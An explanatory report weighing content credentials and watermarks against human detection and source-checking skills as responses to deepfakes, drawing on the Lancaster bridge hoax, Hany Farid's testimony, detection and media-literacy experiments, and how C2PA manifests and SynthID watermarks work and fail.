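# Provenance and watermarking versus human discernment as the answer to synthetic media

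## What are the two answers, and who argues for each?

Synthetic media are images, video or audio made or substantially altered with AI. A deepfake is a piece of synthetic media that passes for a real recording, often of a real person. Producing one now takes seconds, and there are two main proposals for how the public should cope. The technical proposal is for companies to attach evidence of origin to media files, so that people can use software to see where a file came from. The human proposal is for people to learn to inspect media for flaws or trace its source themselves.

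Both answers can be applied to a small incident in the north of England. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, and a picture spread on social media that appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped traffic over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. 1News (2025) reported 32 delayed passenger and freight services. The bridge was intact, and the line had fully reopened by 2 a.m., according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025). It remained unclear who made the picture and with what tool. Two weeks later, *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), by the law firm CMS, still described AI as only the suspected origin.

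### What could have helped at Lancaster?

Provenance is information about where a file came from and how it has changed since. The leading open standard is C2PA Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body. Software that follows the standard attaches a manifest to the file, which is a cryptographically signed record of its origin and edits. If the Lancaster picture had come from a tool that does this, and the manifest had survived the upload to social media, a railway controller could have checked it and seen that the image was AI output.

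Here, a watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that software can detect but people cannot notice. A prominent example is SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, which some other AI companies also use. The controller would have needed the right detector, though. Srinivasan pointed out in *Detecting AI fingerprints* (2024) that a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark. Manifests and watermarks are both hidden data, while a label is the notice a viewer sees, such as "AI-generated". A platform may hold the data without showing the label.

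If the controller had checked for a watermark and authenticity data and found neither, the image could still have been real or fake, because most images on the internet have neither, as the digital-rights group EFF has noted. A genuine photograph from a resident's old phone would also have lacked both.

A BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot and identified spots that may have been manipulated, GDN Online reported. A person with practice might have picked out the same places, but suspecting that a picture is fake is not enough reason to send a train across a bridge at night. Dismissing a real picture could have killed people, while believing this one caused a ninety-minute delay, so anything short of near certainty would have led to the same inspection.

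Lord Hendy, the rail minister, explained in a written answer (Department for Transport, *Railways*, 2025) that Network Rail instead treated the picture like an unconfirmed phone call from a member of the public. Its standard response is to stop trains and send staff, and meanwhile to compare the report with information from drivers, CCTV and structural monitoring systems, so nobody has to decide whether the picture itself is genuine.

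### Two skills under one name

"Human discernment" covers two separate skills. Perceptual detection is judging whether media is synthetic by looking or listening. Source checking is judging a claim by who published it and what other sources say, without inspecting the file for flaws. Media literacy teaching helps people evaluate media and may cover either skill or both.

Perceptual detection and source checking fail for different reasons, though arguments about "discernment" often conflate them. Perceptual detection gets harder as generators improve, but source checking does not, because CCTV footage of an intact bridge contradicts a fake showing it damaged, however realistic the fake is. Source checking needs other sources and time to find them, and the first video from a war zone may have no independent footage to compare it with. An experiment in which people cannot tell real faces from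 synthetic ones is therefore evidence against relying on perceptual detection, but it has no bearing on source checking.

### Hany Farid's position

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, helped establish digital forensics as a field more than twenty years ago. His statements on whether to rely on technology or human judgment are mixed.

Farid's method began with a forgery from the 2004 US election, a composite of two photographs that placed the candidate John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda at a protest. Farid reasoned that people from different photographs would be lit differently. He has checked ever since whether scenes obey the laws of physics, as Kai Kupferschmidt recounts in a profile for *Science* that Longreads excerpted. If a scene has one light source, a straight line from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it leads back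 to the light. An analyst who draws several such lines across a photograph should find that they meet at one spot, and if they do not, the scene is suspect. Lines joining objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are parallel in space, so in the photograph they should also converge on a single point. These checks rely more on measuring than on looking, and they are slow.

Farid also cofounded GetReal, a company that specialises in detecting deepfakes, as Maiberg noted in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)* (2026). Such a company benefits from the claim that the public cannot spot fakes unaided, which is a reason to look at the experiments as well as his testimony.

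Farid has become pessimistic about his own ability to spot fakes. In GBH's *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*, he described playing three clips of his own voice, one of them a clone, and not being sure which was which. Saslow's June 2026 profile of him in the *New York Times*, *The World's Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*, opens with a video that purported to show an American-made missile hitting a school in Iran, where more than 150 people had died. After days of reviewing convincing fakes, Farid's first instinct was that this was another one. "I don't trust anything," he said in a passage reprinted in theOrcasonian's *In the age of A.I., Hany Farid is struggling*, and he predicted that within a year or two the human visual system would be "utterly useless". He was already failing his own tests, according to the extract in beSpacific's *The World's Leading Deepfake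 Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*.

Farid has not given up on forensics to the same degree. In a lecture that Saslow attended, and that UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026) quotes at length, he said he could still solve almost any case, but not quickly enough. An average social media post has a half-life of under 90 seconds, and he reckoned that the contest is over within 20 minutes. Weeks later he said in a broadcast interview, as summarized in Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), that deepfakes were evading tools he had created. The two statements are consistent only if automated tools now miss fakes that a slow investigation would still catch.

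In November 2024 he testified about Content Credentials and watermarks at a hearing that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025). He recommended that every AI generation service adopt the C2PA standard. He said that signing media at the point of creation was the only tool that then worked "at scale", meaning for billions of uploads a day. He was comparing it with forensic detection after the fact, not with public education. He put the accuracy of forensic detection at 90 to 95 percent on a good day. Even at 95 percent, a detector would get fifty million files wrong in every billion. He also said that a sophisticated attacker can strip out both the attached data and the watermark, and that even combined with a stored fingerprint of the file they are "not bulletproof", though they remove a good part of the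 problem.

In the same testimony, Farid said the average consumer can do "nothing" to tell real from fake. He argued that tips about seven fingers or mismatched earrings stop working as the generators improve, and leave people with a false sense of security. He then recommended a family code word for emergency calls and a national school programme on checking facts and recognising disinformation. He therefore rejects perceptual detection for the public but supports something close to source checking.

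In the Scientific American interview *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid described how an attacker cloned his voice and phoned a lawyer he was working with on a sensitive case. The call appeared to come from Farid's own number. The lawyer became suspicious and called Farid back, which revealed that the first call was fake, and the two agreed on a code word for the rest of the case. Farid said in the interview that public awareness limits the damage but does not solve the problem, and he puts more weight on legal liability for the companies involved.

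### The case for provenance, and the liar's dividend

Others rely on human judgment even less than Farid does. Siwei Lyu, who develops forensic tools at the University at Buffalo, expects fakes that behave like a particular person over time, including entire video-call participants synthesised live. Lyu (2026) argued that the meaningful defence will then have to be infrastructure, including signed provenance and forensic software. Companies that build provenance systems, which have a commercial interest in their adoption, agree. In a statement to the US Senate, Mounir Ibrahim of the provenance firm Truepic called an open standard the best option at internet scale, while conceding that it is not a complete solution. He objected to proprietary watermarks because other companies' systems cannot read them and publishing the decoder would help bad actors add or remove them.

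The strongest argument for provenance is that it can help show that real recordings are genuine. As the public learns how good fakes have become, it gets easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend. Farid gave the Senate the example of a family who sued Tesla after a fatal crash and relied on a 2016 recording in which Elon Musk said that two of its models could already drive themselves more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker did not accept that his fame let him avoid the recording in this way. Unlike a court, a voter watching a clip on a phone doesn't have months to examine it or the power to call witnesses. Finding no flaws in a clip does not prove it genuine, and a public that has learned to look for flaws may just doubt more. A signature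 made inside the camera at the moment of recording is positive evidence that the clip is genuine. Andy Parsons of Adobe said in his own statement to the Senate that the standard was meant to help creators "prove what's true", which describes this use better than it describes catching forgers, who can decline to sign anything.

Critics respond that marks can mislead too. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) warned of false confidence in content marked as genuine, a criticism similar to Farid's of tips for spotting fakes. Marks can also help people discredit real images. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Jessica Young, who co-chaired a Microsoft study of authentication methods, gave the example of a real photograph of a stadium crowd. Someone who wants to deny the size of the crowd makes one trivial AI edit in a corner,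 and current methods then flag the picture as AI-generated.

### The case for teaching people

Matthew Groh and Negar Kamali of Northwestern University are among the researchers who train people in perceptual detection. They do so because automated detectors lose accuracy when a platform compresses or crops an image, and a detector trained on one generator's output often misses the next generator's, which leaves the decision to a human analyst. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites the Lancaster bridge case as the kind of error the training is meant to prevent, and reports that half an hour of teaching improved analysts' accuracy. It also describes a study in which Stefan Feuerriegel and two coauthors compared five kinds of digital-literacy teaching and found that pointing out typical flaws worked best.

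Farid's objection that today's flaws will be gone tomorrow applies more to some parts of the Northwestern training than to others. The training covers malformed hands and plastic-looking skin, which better generators can fix. It also covers scenes that make no historical or cultural sense, and the knowledge needed to spot these should stay useful for longer. Finally, it covers inconsistent shadows, reflections and perspective, which Farid himself measures. But trainees judge shadows by eye, a rougher version of what Farid does with a pencil, and he no longer trusts judgments made by eye.

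Advocates of source checking avoid this dispute. Sam Wineburg, an education researcher at Stanford, promotes lateral reading, the fact-checker's habit of leaving a page to see what others say about its publisher. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, teaches a routine called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its original context. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, promotes the broader teaching of media and information literacy in schools. The best argument for this approach is that it works the same way on a synthetic video, an old photograph with a false caption, and a written lie. It also needs no cooperation from the company that made the generator. Villpress reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects users to move in this direction anyway, starting from doubt and paying more attention to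 who is sharing something and why.

However, the two camps within "discernment" do not fully trust each other's methods. Kamali and colleagues think general media-literacy programmes have had limited effect, and cite evidence that searching online to verify a false story can make people more likely to believe it.

The case for education meets the least resistance when the problem is fraud. When a senator asked what policymakers must do to protect older people from AI scams, Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, answered that user education was, "sadly", the most important thing. He had in mind a family safe word and warning signs such as false urgency and a request for payment in gift cards. People can use all of these even if they can't tell that a voice is fake.

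Several of these people think both answers are necessary, though they mean different things by it. Farid told the Senate that forensic work, public education and regulation should fill the gaps that credentials leave. Kamali and colleagues want visual training alongside automated detectors. The Microsoft study concluded that no single method can prevent deception, and Young, who was thinking mainly of technical methods, worried that they would backfire if people misunderstood them. So even the technical answer requires some teaching, because viewers have to learn that a missing credential isn't evidence that something is fake.

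## How well can people tell, and does teaching help?

Farid told the Senate that the average consumer can do "nothing" to tell real from fake. Researchers have tested this for years, usually by showing volunteers one clip or picture at a time and asking whether it is real. Normally half the items are fake, so a person who guesses would score about 50%. *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average score of 55.5%, with a margin of error that includes 50%. People scored 62% on audio, 57% on video and 53% on still images. The search for papers ended in October 2024, so these averages reflect generators that are now old.

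### Unaided eyes and ears

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with the commercial service ElevenLabs and played short clips to 604 listeners. About half the listeners judged whether each voice was real, and they correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The others, who did not know that any of the voices were synthetic, heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they judged that the same person was speaking about 80% of the time. They rarely matched two different people who sounded alike, so they weren't just agreeing with everything. The second result matters more for phone fraud, because a parent who answers a call is listening for whether the caller is their child and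 may not consider that the voice could be synthetic.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated an online listening game that Müller had run in 2021. This time 1,768 players judged real voices and fakes from 138 speech generators. They caught 71.2% of the fakes, down from 72.9% in 2021, but recognised only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have begun to distrust real speech but have not become worse at detecting fakes.

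The steady figure for fakes partly reflects the mix of generators. Against commercial systems, which a fraudster can easily rent, players caught only 61.3% of fakes, almost the same as in the ElevenLabs experiment. The drop in accuracy on real voices is harder to interpret, because the two rounds used different recordings and different self-selected players. If the newer real clips sounded stranger, players would have doubted them more even if public attitudes had not changed.

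Results for video vary even more. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. Viewers recognised as fake 79% of the clips animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated by Google's Veo 3 from a written description, which is worse than guessing. They recognised 64% of the real clips overall and 48% of the real nature footage. However, the researchers used only six clips for each technique and different software for each, so the gap may reflect the particular generators as much as the techniques.

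In a larger study, *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, nine of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The average score was 62.5%, close to the 62% participants had predicted beforehand, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. People who were surer of their individual answers than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the clips and more inclined to think they were human-made. This correlation doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing. Still, people who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be more overconfident on all three of the study's measures, so a course that mainly makes people feel competent could do harm.

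However, there is good evidence that people can spot some synthetic faces without training. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators released between 2020 and 2025. Before any training, participants judged 75% to 82% of single images correctly when the fakes came from GPT-5, but only 57% to 58% when they came from StyleGAN2, the oldest of the five. Faces from GPT-5 often have an idealised, over-polished look that is obvious at a glance, while StyleGAN's mistakes are in small details such as earrings and skin texture.

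It is less clear how far this extends beyond the experiment. The study covered only faces and used them as generated, whereas a forger can discard the bad ones and retouch the rest. All the real photographs came from one collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ, which StyleGAN's developers also used to train their standard face models. Unlike GPT-5 faces, StyleGAN faces would therefore resemble the real photographs in framing and style, which may explain part of the difference. Newer generators have also replaced the version of GPT-5 used in the study.

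Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, also found that people detect deepfakes fairly well. They tested 200 viewers on two sets of deepfakes, one built from YouTube footage and the other from phone recordings of people at home whose faces had been swapped. Viewers averaged 74% and 78% accuracy, while 95 automated detectors averaged 61% and 54%. Combining the ratings of several viewers raised accuracy to 89% and 93%. When viewers were wrong, they had mostly accepted fakes as real, whereas the detectors had mostly flagged genuine videos. Face-swapping leaves the rest of the footage real, so these results may not apply to fully generated clips.

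No single percentage describes how well people can spot synthetic media, and a person who is good with one medium may be poor with another. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found no sign that people who were better at spotting synthetic faces were also better at spotting synthetic voices. Participants' confidence tracked their accuracy for faces but not for voices, so people can't rely on feeling certain about a voice on the phone.

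### What a verdict of "fake" is worth

These experiments make fakes look easier to deal with than they are, because half the items are fake. Suppose instead that 5% of the recordings a person hears are fake, and that the person performs like the average player in the 2026 listening game. Out of 1,000 recordings, 50 are fake and 950 are real. The listener catches 71.2% of the fakes, or about 36. The listener also wrongly doubts 35.9% of the real recordings, or about 341. That makes 377 verdicts of "fake", of which 36 are right:

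0.05 × 0.712 / (0.05 × 0.712 + 0.95 × 0.359) ≈ 0.09

Only about 9% of the clips this listener calls fake are fake. When the listener calls a clip real, the chance that it is genuine rises only from 95% to just under 98%.

Getting better at catching fakes would hardly change this. A listener who caught all 50 fakes but still doubted 341 real recordings would be right 13% of the time when calling a recording fake, compared with 27% for one who caught no more fakes than before but recognised 90% of the real recordings. The fall in recognition of real voices therefore matters, if it is genuine. At the 2021 rates, the same listener would have doubted about 82 fewer real recordings in every thousand.

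The calculation assumes that people stay just as suspicious when fakes are rare, but many would probably relax. It also applies to recordings in general rather than to a call from someone claiming to be a grandson who needs bail money within the hour. If half of such calls were fake, about two-thirds of the calls that listeners judged fake would be fake. Most of the improvement comes from the circumstances of the call, which the listener can judge without hearing anything wrong with the voice.

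### Teaching people to see flaws

Training can help people spot fake images. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, gave 1,200 Americans one of five short lessons or none. The lessons were written tips about common flaws, the same tips with example pictures, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work. They improved people's ability to identify fake images by up to 13 percentage points, and none significantly reduced trust in real images. The benefit had weakened when participants were tested again two weeks later, according to *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, a summary of the experiment.

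Earlier lessons in spotting fakes often made people trust real images less, so keeping that trust intact is an achievement. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, training raised accuracy on fake face portraits by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real ones by 5. If 5% of images were fake, people with this training would catch about 10 more fakes in every thousand images but doubt about 48 more real ones.

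Kamali and colleagues reported a better outcome for the 32 intelligence analysts they taught, but their figures don't support it. They reported a gain of 9 points from a baseline of 72%, driven by a gain of 14.2 points on real images. One group judged image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. The 9 points is the amount by which one group's improvement exceeded the other's. Because both groups had the lesson, its effect cancels in the subtraction, leaving mainly a difference in difficulty between the two image sets.

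Averaging the two groups' improvements removes the difference in difficulty. Calculated that way from the published regression table, the gain is about 5 or 6 points overall, with roughly 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones. A second analysis in the paper, which does average over the two groups, also suggests that the analysts became better at telling the two kinds of image apart and, if anything, slightly more likely to answer "AI". The lesson still seems to have helped, and it did not make the analysts worse on real photographs. But with only 32 people, a change of 3 points on real images could easily be chance.

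Guo and colleagues asked whether a lesson should cover flaws in general or those of one generator. One group watched a five-minute video about all five generators and answered ten practice questions. The other group watched a shorter video and answered five questions about the generator whose faces they would judge. The table gives average accuracy on single images before and after the lesson.

| Generator | General lesson | Lesson on that generator |
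|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The general lesson did not help people with GPT-5 faces, and it made them 6.8 points worse at telling Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces from real ones. Participants were already good at spotting the Stable Diffusion faces, but after hearing about a long list of possible flaws, they began to see those flaws in real photographs. The specific lesson avoided this problem, but someone looking at a suspicious post does not know which generator's flaws to study.

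Five months later, 342 of the participants came back, and none of the 20 comparisons showed a significant decline. This suggests that people remembered the lesson, though those who enjoyed the task may have been more likely to return. The follow-up used faces from the same five generators, so it does not show whether the lesson would have worked on a generator released in the meantime.

There is reason to doubt that it would. Before the experiment, the researchers had catalogued the flaws in 100 images from each generator. More than half of the faces with glasses from the three oldest generators had mismatched frames or lenses, but none from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5 did. Malformed teeth had disappeared as well. The over-polished look appeared in more than half the images from the two newest generators and in none from the older three. Someone who learned in 2021 to check the glasses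 would have found nothing wrong with them in a GPT-5 portrait, and might have taken them as a sign that it was real. The polished look could disappear too, since it is a style that a developer can change. Guo and colleagues expect any fixed list of flaws to go out of date quickly.

### Checking the source instead

Source checking avoids this problem, but people have to know where to look and make the effort. Most of the experiments test the habit on news stories and web pages rather than synthetic media, so they don't measure how well it works against deepfakes.

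Early results were mixed. In 2020 Guess and colleagues tested Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News", which improved Americans' ability to tell true news from false by 26.5%. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reports that the effect later fell from 0.20 standard deviations, which counts as small, to 0.08.

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which they asked Americans to judge recent news articles, and encouraged or required some of them to search online first. Searching made people about a fifth more likely to believe a false article. In one experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed their answer to false.

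The last of the five experiments recorded people's Google results, and the harm was concentrated among those who got low-quality ones. Unreliable outlets copy stories from one another and use distinctive phrases, so searching for one of those phrases may return only more versions of the same story. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void. A new deepfake could easily fall into one, because reporters need time to check it.

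These participants, though, were encouraged to search without being taught much about how to do it. In a German trial of 2,666 adults, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), one group learned to look up the publisher and another learned to look up the claim. Both groups improved slightly, and neither became more likely to believe false material. Two weeks later, neither group differed detectably from people who had received no lesson.

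Teaching people to spot misinformation can also make them distrust true information, depending on what they learn to check. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and warned that fact-checks and media-literacy tips can make people doubt accurate information. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* compared two kinds of advice in an experiment with 1,336 people. Participants who learned to look for suspicious features, such as odd formatting, grew more sceptical of both true and false news. Those who learned to consult outside sources believed more of the true news and less of the false. This is the best direct evidence for teaching people to check sources rather than look for flaws, although the experiment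 used news stories, not deepfakes.

Lessons in source checking work on average. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies and showed an improvement of 0.42 standard deviations, with the largest effects from lateral reading. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly show anything from slight harm to a large benefit.

Ordinary schools have found it hard to make the benefit last. Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, followed 459 Swedish students and found no significant improvement three months after a fact-checking workshop, a game about disinformation or a set of subject lessons. They had planned for 1,000 students, so the study could have missed a small effect. The students had also learned about reverse image search, which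 finds earlier copies of a picture, but their use of it remained low, according to Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025).

Lack of effort may be as much of an obstacle as lack of skill. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than false news when asked to judge it, but they are rarely asked outside an experiment. It also found that people were somewhat better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones, so a lesson that only makes them more suspicious doesn't address the error they are more prone to, which is doubting true stories.

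One school trial, reported in *Building resilience against online misinformation* (Marten and Stadtler, 2025), did test source checking on deepfakes. It compared two courses for 366 pupils in the seventh and eighth grades. In one course, pupils spent four 90-minute lessons investigating sources and comparing claims with other evidence, including exercises with possible deepfake videos. These pupils became better than the others at telling credible sources from poor ones and at checking misleading claims, and they were still better at a later test. However, they were no better at checking whether a video was a deepfake. Unlike Network Rail, a pupil with a suspicious video has no cameras or drivers to consult and must find independent evidence online.

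## How do content credentials and watermarks work, and where do they fail?

The pupils in that trial had only the video and whatever they could find online. Content Credentials and watermarks put some of the missing evidence in the file itself. Content Credentials hold a detailed record, but anyone can remove it, even by accident. A watermark holds far less information but usually survives ordinary copying and editing.

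### One photograph, from camera to viewer

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the C2PA standard, such as Leica's M11-P. The camera's software first writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. In the example from C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, these include camera details and a thumbnail of the image.

The software also computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a different one. Including the hash ties the record to this photograph. Without it, a forger could attach a genuine record to another picture.

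The software then wraps the assertions in what C2PA calls a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one. The public key comes with a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority states whose key it is. A forger could make a certificate in Leica's name, so the viewer's software also needs a trust list of the authorities and products that C2PA accepts. If the signature has a trusted timestamp, the software can confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the camera signed the claim.

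If a picture editor crops the photograph, the old hash no longer matches. Editing software that follows the standard adds a new manifest with a new hash and keeps the earlier manifest as history. When only the record changes, such as when the photographer removes an assertion, C2PA's guidance allows a lighter "update manifest" because the picture is the same.

A viewer's software finds the manifest, checks the signature and the trust list, recomputes the hash from the file and compares it with the one in the manifest. If everything matches, the holder of a particular key signed the manifest, and neither the manifest nor the picture has changed since.

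None of this proves that the scene is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged event, and a genuine photograph can appear under a false caption. The signer may also have made false assertions. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. Content Credentials make source checking easier because the viewer can reliably learn who signed the picture, but the viewer still has to decide whether to believe the signer.

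The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and some social media sites discard it when a user uploads a file.

### A signal in the pixels

A watermark avoids that problem because it is part of the picture. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google DeepMind's version works. It has two neural networks. An encoder takes a finished image and alters it slightly, and a decoder takes any image and computes a score for whether the alteration is present. The developers train the two together, on images that they have cropped, compressed or otherwise changed at random. In simplified form, they look for the encoder f and decoder g that

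minimise the average error of g on t(f(x)) and t(x), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, t is a random change such as cropping, d measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference the developers will accept. A larger ε makes the mark easier to detect after such changes, but also easier to see. Hiding more information makes the mark more fragile. Images with little detail, such as logos or nearly uniform backgrounds, are hard to mark invisibly, so developers may leave some of them unmarked.

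Because the encoder works on finished images, it can mark the output of any generator. This made it practical for Google to offer SynthID to other companies.

How sure can a detector be? Consider a generic watermark that hides a known sequence of 100 bits. In an unmarked image, each bit the detector reads matches the sequence by chance half the time, so about 50 will match. The chance that at least 75 match is

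P(X ≥ 75) = Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰, for k from 75 to 100, ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷

or about 3 false alarms in 10 million. The price of so strict a test is that it misses marks that editing has damaged. The table shows what happens if the detector still reads 80% or 70% of a marked image's bits correctly on average.

| Matches required | False alarms per 10 million unmarked images | Marks missed at 80% | Marks missed at 70% |
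|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 284,000 | almost none | 1% |
| 70 | about 390 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 75 | about 3 | 9% | 84% |

Gowal and colleagues warn that this formula can give the wrong false-alarm rate for real watermarks, because bits read from unmarked images do not behave like fair coin flips. They instead set SynthID's threshold by running the decoder on large collections of real images, and they can have the decoder return no verdict when the score is unclear.

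Google tested SynthID-O, the variant it offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday alteration. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% on unmarked images, it detected 99.98% of watermarks on average, and 99.72% when each alteration was at its most severe. The best rival detected 83.37% in the severe test. These are Google's figures for its own product, and the alterations did not include deliberate attacks.

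Even so, this is far better than human performance. In the earlier example, where 5% of recordings were fake, only about 9% of the recordings a listener called fake actually were. When a detector with SynthID-O's average rates reported a mark, it would be right about 98% of the time. But that figure assumes that every fake carries a mark, which is not a safe assumption.

### Using one to recover the other

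SynthID-O can hide 136 bits in an image, which is far too few for a manifest's thumbnail and editing history but enough for a reference number. A company can store a copy of each manifest in a database and put its reference number in the watermark. If a website later strips the manifest from the file, a checker can use the number to fetch the stored copy and compare the hash it contains with the picture.

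Young and colleagues assessed how reliable provenance checks would be if a company used manifests, watermarks and fingerprints together. A fingerprint is a code computed from a picture's appearance, which the company stores so that it can find near-copies. The researchers listed 60 combinations of results that the three checks could return, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in each of those either the attached manifest was valid and its hash matched, or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched.

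This does not mean that a third of real files would pass, since the combinations are not equally common and most files have no manifest. The recovery route is also limited, because if a platform recompresses a picture as well as stripping its manifest, the hash changes and the result drops to low confidence. The watermark may still show that the picture came from an AI tool. Young and colleagues suggest that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, but platforms that followed this strictly would not tell users about many AI images they could recognise.

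The high-confidence results also assume that a company created and signed the file on its own secure servers. Cameras and personal computers are harder to protect because the owner controls the device and may be able to tamper with the software that writes the assertions. A valid signature could then cover false assertions. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results. They propose using a secure enclave, a part of the chip that the rest of the device cannot interfere with. Current phones come closer to this than PCs. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets a certificate reflect how secure the signing device is, but the industry has not settled on how to show this to viewers.

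This weakens the best argument for provenance, that a camera's signature can defeat the liar's dividend. The signature matters most when a witness films an abuse that powerful people will deny. That witness may have a cheap phone and no internet connection, so the footage may carry a weak signature or none.

### Making real media look fake

Young's stadium photograph, with its one trivial AI edit, is an example of what the Microsoft study calls a reversal attack. Every technical part of the system works correctly, and the manifest accurately records that someone used an AI tool. The damage comes from a label that reduces this record to "AI-generated". A viewer who could see the original thumbnail and the edited corner would understand at once that the crowd was real. Platforms can do much to prevent this attack, but only by keeping more of the manifest and showing viewers more than a one-word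 label.

Someone can also disguise a synthetic picture as a camera photograph by removing its marks and signing it with a stolen certificate. The picture will pass the check until somebody reports the theft and the trust list is updated.

Watermarks can also be forged. If an attacker puts an AI company's mark on a real photograph, the detector will report it as AI output. To make this harder, Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID's mark to depend on each image's content, so that a mark taken from one picture should not work on another. They also suggest requiring a match with a stored fingerprint before accepting a mark as genuine.

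### How robust can a watermark be?

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that, under assumptions they consider natural, no watermark can be strong. They define a strong watermark as one that an attacker with realistic computing power cannot erase without significantly damaging the quality of the output. They expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve. They also used their attack to remove existing text and image watermarks with only minor loss of quality.

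The proof concerns determined attackers, so it does not contradict Google's results on cropping and compression. It also does not mean that removal takes few resources or that most people will attempt it. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and resource-intensive. Once a weakness appears, they can update the decoder, but they cannot change the mark in billions of images already in circulation.

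A forger may not need to remove any marks. Many image generators are open source, so anyone can download and run them, and Young and colleagues expect malicious content from these models to carry no marks. Better watermarks would not help with such files. Marks are most useful for the output of mainstream tools when people make no effort to hide its origin. That leaves out the most careful deceivers but covers much synthetic media, including pictures that start as jokes and later mislead strangers.

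### What platforms do with the marks

Platforms often fail to label AI content even when it comes from mainstream tools and nobody has tried to disguise its origin. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported on a test in which it published 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

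Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

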